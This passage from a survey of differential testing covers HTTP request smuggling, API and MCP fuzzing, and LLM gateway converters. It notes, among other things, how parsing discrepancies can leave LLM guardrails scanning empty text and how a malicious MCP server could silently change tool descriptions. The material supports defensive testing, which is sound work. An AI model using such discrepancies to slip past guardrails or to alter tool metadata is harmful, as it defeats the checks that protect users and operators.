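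These fuzzers' usual targets also differ from LLM gateways. *APFuzz* (2026) describes ProFuzzBench, a widely used benchmark of 13 servers for 10 protocols, all written in C or C++. In those languages, a malformed message can easily corrupt memory and crash the server. LiteLLM is written mainly in Python, which prevents most such errors, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would probably find less.

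### Disagreement as a test oracle

A crash is easy to recognize as a fault because a server should never crash, whatever message it receives. A skipped guardrail may leave no such sign, so the tester has to know that the guardrail should have run.

Differential testing uses a second implementation in place of that knowledge. Let *fᵢ(x)* be program *i*'s interpretation of message *x*. If *fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x)*, at least one program is wrong or the protocol allows both interpretations. The comparison doesn't show which of these is the case, and it can't detect a mistake that all the programs share.

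*NEZHA* presents a general tool that uses such comparisons to find bugs that cause no crash. It favors inputs that make the programs run new combinations of code paths. *ParDiff* compares programs without running them by extracting a model of the message format from each program's code. In 14 protocols with two implementations each, it found 41 logical bugs.

### How two web servers can disagree

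Many websites have a chain of servers. A front server, such as a proxy or cache, filters requests, spreads the load or saves replies for reuse. A back server produces the replies. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) divides the known discrepancies between such servers into three classes.

| Class | What the servers interpret differently | Possible harm |
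|---|---|---|
| Path | Which page or function the client wants | A cache saves a private account page as if it were a public image |
| Host | Which website the request is for | A cache stores an attacker's file under a legitimate site's name |
| Framing | Where one request ends and the next begins | A hidden request gets past the front server's access rules |

LiteLLM's Host header flaw was a similar disagreement, but between two parts of one server.

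Framing errors are possible because one connection can carry many requests back to back. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that every server on the path must work out the request boundaries itself. HTTP/1.1 has two ways to indicate a request's length, and servers sometimes differ in which one they use. In request smuggling, the front server forwards what it parses as one request, but the back server parses it as two, so the front server has never checked the second.

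Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) built T-Reqs, a fuzzer that looks for this problem. It generates valid requests from a grammar, mutates them and sends them through several proxies. A reference parser then reads what each proxy forwarded, and T-Reqs reports differences in the message bodies.

*HDiff* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) extracted its grammar from the HTTP standard and also tested back servers. A small script on each back server reported the body, address and Host header the server had read, so HDiff could find disagreements about paths and hosts as well as framing.

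T-Reqs examined only proxies, so it couldn't find faults in back servers. It also tested requests one at a time, so it missed faults that need several messages on one connection. Neither tool used its results to guide later tests, so both discarded any input that caused no disagreement, even if changing a single bit would have exposed one.

### The HTTP Garden

In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) assembled 32 back servers and 19 front servers, which can form 608 pairs. The back servers include Apache, nginx, Node.js and several Python servers. Twelve of the front servers are proxy programs, and seven are cloud services from companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Google.

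The researchers configured each back server to reply with its own interpretation of the request, listing the version, address, headers and body in a common format. The front servers forward requests to an echo server, which returns exactly what it received. This shows how each front server changed the request. The fuzzer then works as follows:

1. It sends a sequence of requests to every back server and collects the interpretations. For 11 of the servers, it also records which code ran.
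2. If the interpretations match, it keeps the sequence for further mutation when the servers ran a new combination of code paths.
3. If they differ, it discards differences that the HTTP standard allows.
4. It sends the remaining sequences through the front servers and keeps those that still cause a disagreement after at least one front server has forwarded them.
5. It groups sequences on which the same pairs of servers disagree, because they probably have the same cause.

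The third step is needed because the standard leaves many choices to the server, such as whether to accept certain requests that don't state their length. Before fuzzing starts, the Garden sends each server a set of diagnostic requests and records its permitted quirks. The fourth step removes disagreements that every front server in the collection would correct, although one outside the collection might not.

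Kallus and colleagues found 122 distinct disagreements, and vendors had patched 68 of them by the time of the paper. The researchers judged 39 of the bugs they reported to be exploitable. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities listed in the paper concern back-end servers, which T-Reqs didn't examine.

Most of the exploitable cases described in detail need two servers, but some need only one faulty component:

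| Cause | Example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| A number parser accepts notations that HTTP forbids | Python servers behind Apache Traffic Server | Both servers in a chain |
| Servers recognize different line endings | Node.js behind services from Akamai or Google | Both servers in a chain |
| Servers treat empty items in a list differently | Gunicorn behind Microsoft's Azure service | Both servers in a chain |
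| A proxy changes a header after checking it | OpenBSD's relayd in front of any server | The proxy alone |
| A malformed message causes a crash or endless loop | OpenBSD's httpd, Cesanta Mongoose | A single server |

The choice of implementations affects which faults a comparison can find. AIOHTTP, Gunicorn and Tornado are separate Python servers, but all three accepted the same malformed numbers because they used Python's built-in parser. Comparing only those three wouldn't have revealed a disagreement. The Garden found this number-parsing fault because it also tested servers that used different parsers.

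These results are strong evidence that the Garden finds real faults that earlier tools missed. They don't show how much faster or more thorough it is, because Kallus and colleagues had no practical way to match each tool's disagreements to the underlying bugs. A person still has to turn a reported disagreement into a demonstrated attack.

### Vendors' responses and later HTTP work

The three Python servers fixed their number parsing, and Node.js fixed its line endings in version 21.2.0. Google and Akamai also changed their services to block the Node.js problem, but Kallus and colleagues tested both changes in the Garden and found that neither prevented the attack. Akamai then promised a better fix, while Google had not yet replied.

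HAProxy, a widely used proxy, followed the standard but forwarded some length values in a form that LiteSpeed, a web server, misread. HAProxy's maintainers changed this behavior anyway to protect LiteSpeed servers behind it. Some researchers have argued that nobody should be held responsible for faults that arise only when servers interact, but Kallus and colleagues hold every party responsible. HAProxy's change supports their position in practice because it protected sites that hadn't yet updated LiteSpeed, although it didn't help LiteSpeed servers behind other proxies.

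Later tools cover more of the HTTP exchange. Gudifu, by Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024), uses gray-box fuzzing and compares whole requests. In *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues tested 19 HTTP implementations and compared how they interpret both requests and responses. *WAFFLED* (2025) examines disagreements between applications and web application firewalls, which screen web requests much as guardrails screen prompts.

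Topcuoglu and colleagues designed a way for servers to compare their interpretations of a request in live traffic rather than in the laboratory. Each server attaches a record of how it interpreted the request's address, Host header and boundaries. Later servers compare the record with their own interpretation and close the connection if the two differ. The researchers built prototypes for Apache, nginx, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare, and tested the design on three cases based on real attacks. The design doesn't require anyone to predict the malformed message, but it protects only the parts of the request that the servers record.

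### Fuzzing web APIs

A REST API is a set of web addresses through which programs use a service. *REST-ler* (2018) introduced a fuzzer, now usually called RESTler, that builds sequences of requests from an API's published specification. If one request creates an item and another needs that item's identifier, RESTler sends them in that order and passes the identifier along. It can therefore reach later stages of a session without a handwritten state model.

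*Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes three ways RESTler can extend its sequences. RESTler can add every compatible request to every sequence, add each request to at most one sequence, or choose at random. The first option is the most thorough, but the number of sequences grows quickly.

RESTler's basic oracle flags server errors, so it would miss a skipped guardrail followed by a normal reply. According to *MINER* (2023), researchers later added checks for specific security rules and a way to compare two versions of an API. These additions can expose some faults even when the server returns a success code.

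*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) credits the fuzzer RESTler with finding vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Azure and Office365. RESTler tests a service as one unit, so a finding alone doesn't show whether one component or a combination caused the vulnerability. Newer fuzzers can also look inside the service. *WuppieFuzz* (Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that can use code coverage to choose its tests, though they evaluated it on Petstore, a sample API.

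### Fuzzing MCP servers and libraries

Most published MCP fuzzing tests one server at a time. *We Scanned 100 MCP Servers and Found 15 Vulnerabilities* (CyberneticsPlus, 2026) used CyberneticsPlus' own scanner and reports faults such as missing access checks and ways to run unauthorized commands. The paper's figures cover individual servers, not chains of servers.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes an assessment of internet-facing MCP servers. The assessment sends each server malformed messages and counts a finding if the error message reveals internal details, such as file paths. A stateful test also requests the server's list of tools twice and flags any change that the server didn't announce.

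The MCP specification recommends that servers announce changes to their tools but doesn't require it, so whether an unannounced change is a fault depends on how strictly one reads the specification. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) found in *Compatibility at a Cost* that the official TypeScript software development kit (SDK), a library for building MCP clients and servers, sends the announcement but the Python SDK doesn't. A harmless server built with the Python SDK could therefore fail the test. But the announcement protects users, because without it a malicious server can change a tool's description unnoticed.

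Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in the specification, of which only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements. They used code analysis, not fuzzing, to look for missing clauses in ten official SDKs and found 1,270 omissions. They classified 1,265 of these as potentially exploitable, so their filter hardly separated dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports they received and gave five high priority, which is better evidence than the classification.

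*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) compared the Python and TypeScript SDKs with the specification instead of with each other. Its tool looked for missing checks in each SDK's code, partly with a language model, and then tried to confirm each one, usually by sending a message that the SDK should reject. The tool confirmed 32 of 83 suspected gaps, and the SDKs' developers agreed with all 32. Only 5 of the 39 gaps flagged by the language model were confirmed, compared with 27 of the 44 found by direct comparison with the specification's message definitions.

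Seven gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 findings represent 25 different gaps:

| Kind of gap | Python only | TypeScript only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of messages | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Behavior during a session | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A perfect comparison of the two SDKs could have revealed the 18 gaps found in only one of them, but not the seven they share. Each SDK passed all 42 applicable checks in the official MCP test suite, so the suite found none of the 25 gaps. It mainly sends valid messages, which can't show whether an SDK rejects invalid ones.

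If a test client uses the same SDK as the server, the client's own validation may block malformed messages before they are sent. Sun and colleagues therefore used a client without an SDK to test 32 public servers. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in their opening messages. Of the 21 that processed a request with a malformed resource identifier, 15 rejected it, five tried to look it up and one accepted it. A server can thus add a check that its library lacks, but many had not added one for the opening messages.

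### A tool result followed through a chain

In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) tested the chain of components that handles a tool result after an MCP server returns it. A client library decodes the result, and an agent framework passes it to the application and the model provider. Patodiya sent 18 prepared results through four Python frameworks, from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft, and compared what each preserved at each stage.

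In 13 cases, at least one framework kept information that another lost. Four cases involved structured data, two involved error flags, and seven involved content such as images and linked files. OpenAI's framework, for example, kept an error flag for the application but left it out of the ordinary request to the model provider. The original message was valid and the framework's output can be too, but without the flag, an application can't rely on the model to notice that a tool failed.

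One prepared result had "deny" in its structured data but "allow" in its text. By default, OpenAI's framework passed only "allow" toward the model; with an optional setting, it passed "deny" instead. No model made a decision in this test, but the test shows how a setting that seems to affect only formatting could affect an access decision.

Some apparent losses were harmless to many applications. OpenAI's framework failed the strict test for rich content 21 times, but 18 of those failures disappeared when Patodiya treated an empty optional field as equivalent to a missing one. The oracle also missed one of 12 planted faults in a trial, a swap of two pieces of text. After a repair, it caught all 12 faults in a new set, and the number of differences found in the main study rose from 11 to 13.

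Patodiya's tests used fixed messages. Another tool, mcp-statecheck, generates sequences of MCP operations and compares the resulting traffic. A July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening handshake and made the protocol stateless, so some tests of session order apply only to older versions. Those versions were still in use, and three of Patodiya's four frameworks couldn't use the newer SDK.

### Comparing LLM converters and gateways

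A tester can send the same request to two format converters that target the same provider and compare their outputs, much as the Garden compares web servers. Deciding which differences matter is harder. The Garden uses the single HTTP standard to filter out permitted differences, but each LLM provider defines its own format. Liu and colleagues found 17 features for which the providers' documentation gave either no guidance or contradictory guidance on conversion. Live tests on Gemini settled 13 of them.

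Reviewers examined 54 suspected conversion faults. They confirmed 31, accepted 11 as legitimate changes and disagreed about the other 12. They agreed more often when the target format had a place for the lost information, and confirmed 23 of those 28 cases as faults.

A majority vote wouldn't reliably identify the correct converter either. When Liu and colleagues tested a system instruction in the middle of a conversation, the six converter configurations produced four different results, and no more than two configurations agreed. Portkey refused every Anthropic-format request meant for OpenAI or Gemini, while two other gateways, Bifrost and new-api, converted such requests but changed information in 187 of 204 cases. A comparison would flag Portkey's refusals, which are inconvenient but don't silently lose information.

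Shared errors are at least as serious a limitation. Liu and colleagues fed 558 converted reply streams to OpenAI's official Python and Node.js libraries. The Python library crashed or silently corrupted the message on 170 streams, the Node.js library did so on 182, and at least one of them failed on 203. Both therefore failed on 149 (170 + 182 − 203), though not necessarily in the same way. A test that compared only whether each library succeeded would have missed those 149 and flagged only the other 54.

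Comparing a program with its own earlier version has the same weakness, because it can reveal a new fault but not one that both versions contain. Liu and colleagues tested 50 consecutive LiteLLM releases, and every one changed the meaning of at least 31 of 51 test requests on the way to OpenAI. Similarly, comparing the eight guardrails affected by LiteLLM's empty scans could have shown perfect agreement even though none of them had received the text.

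The Garden also requires access to each server's interpretation of a request, which is harder to get when someone else runs the gateway. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents GateScope, a framework for auditing such gateways from outside for hidden behavior, such as switching to a cheaper model or cutting a prompt short. Outside tests can reveal some of a gateway's effects, but a normal answer doesn't show whether a guardrail received the full prompt.
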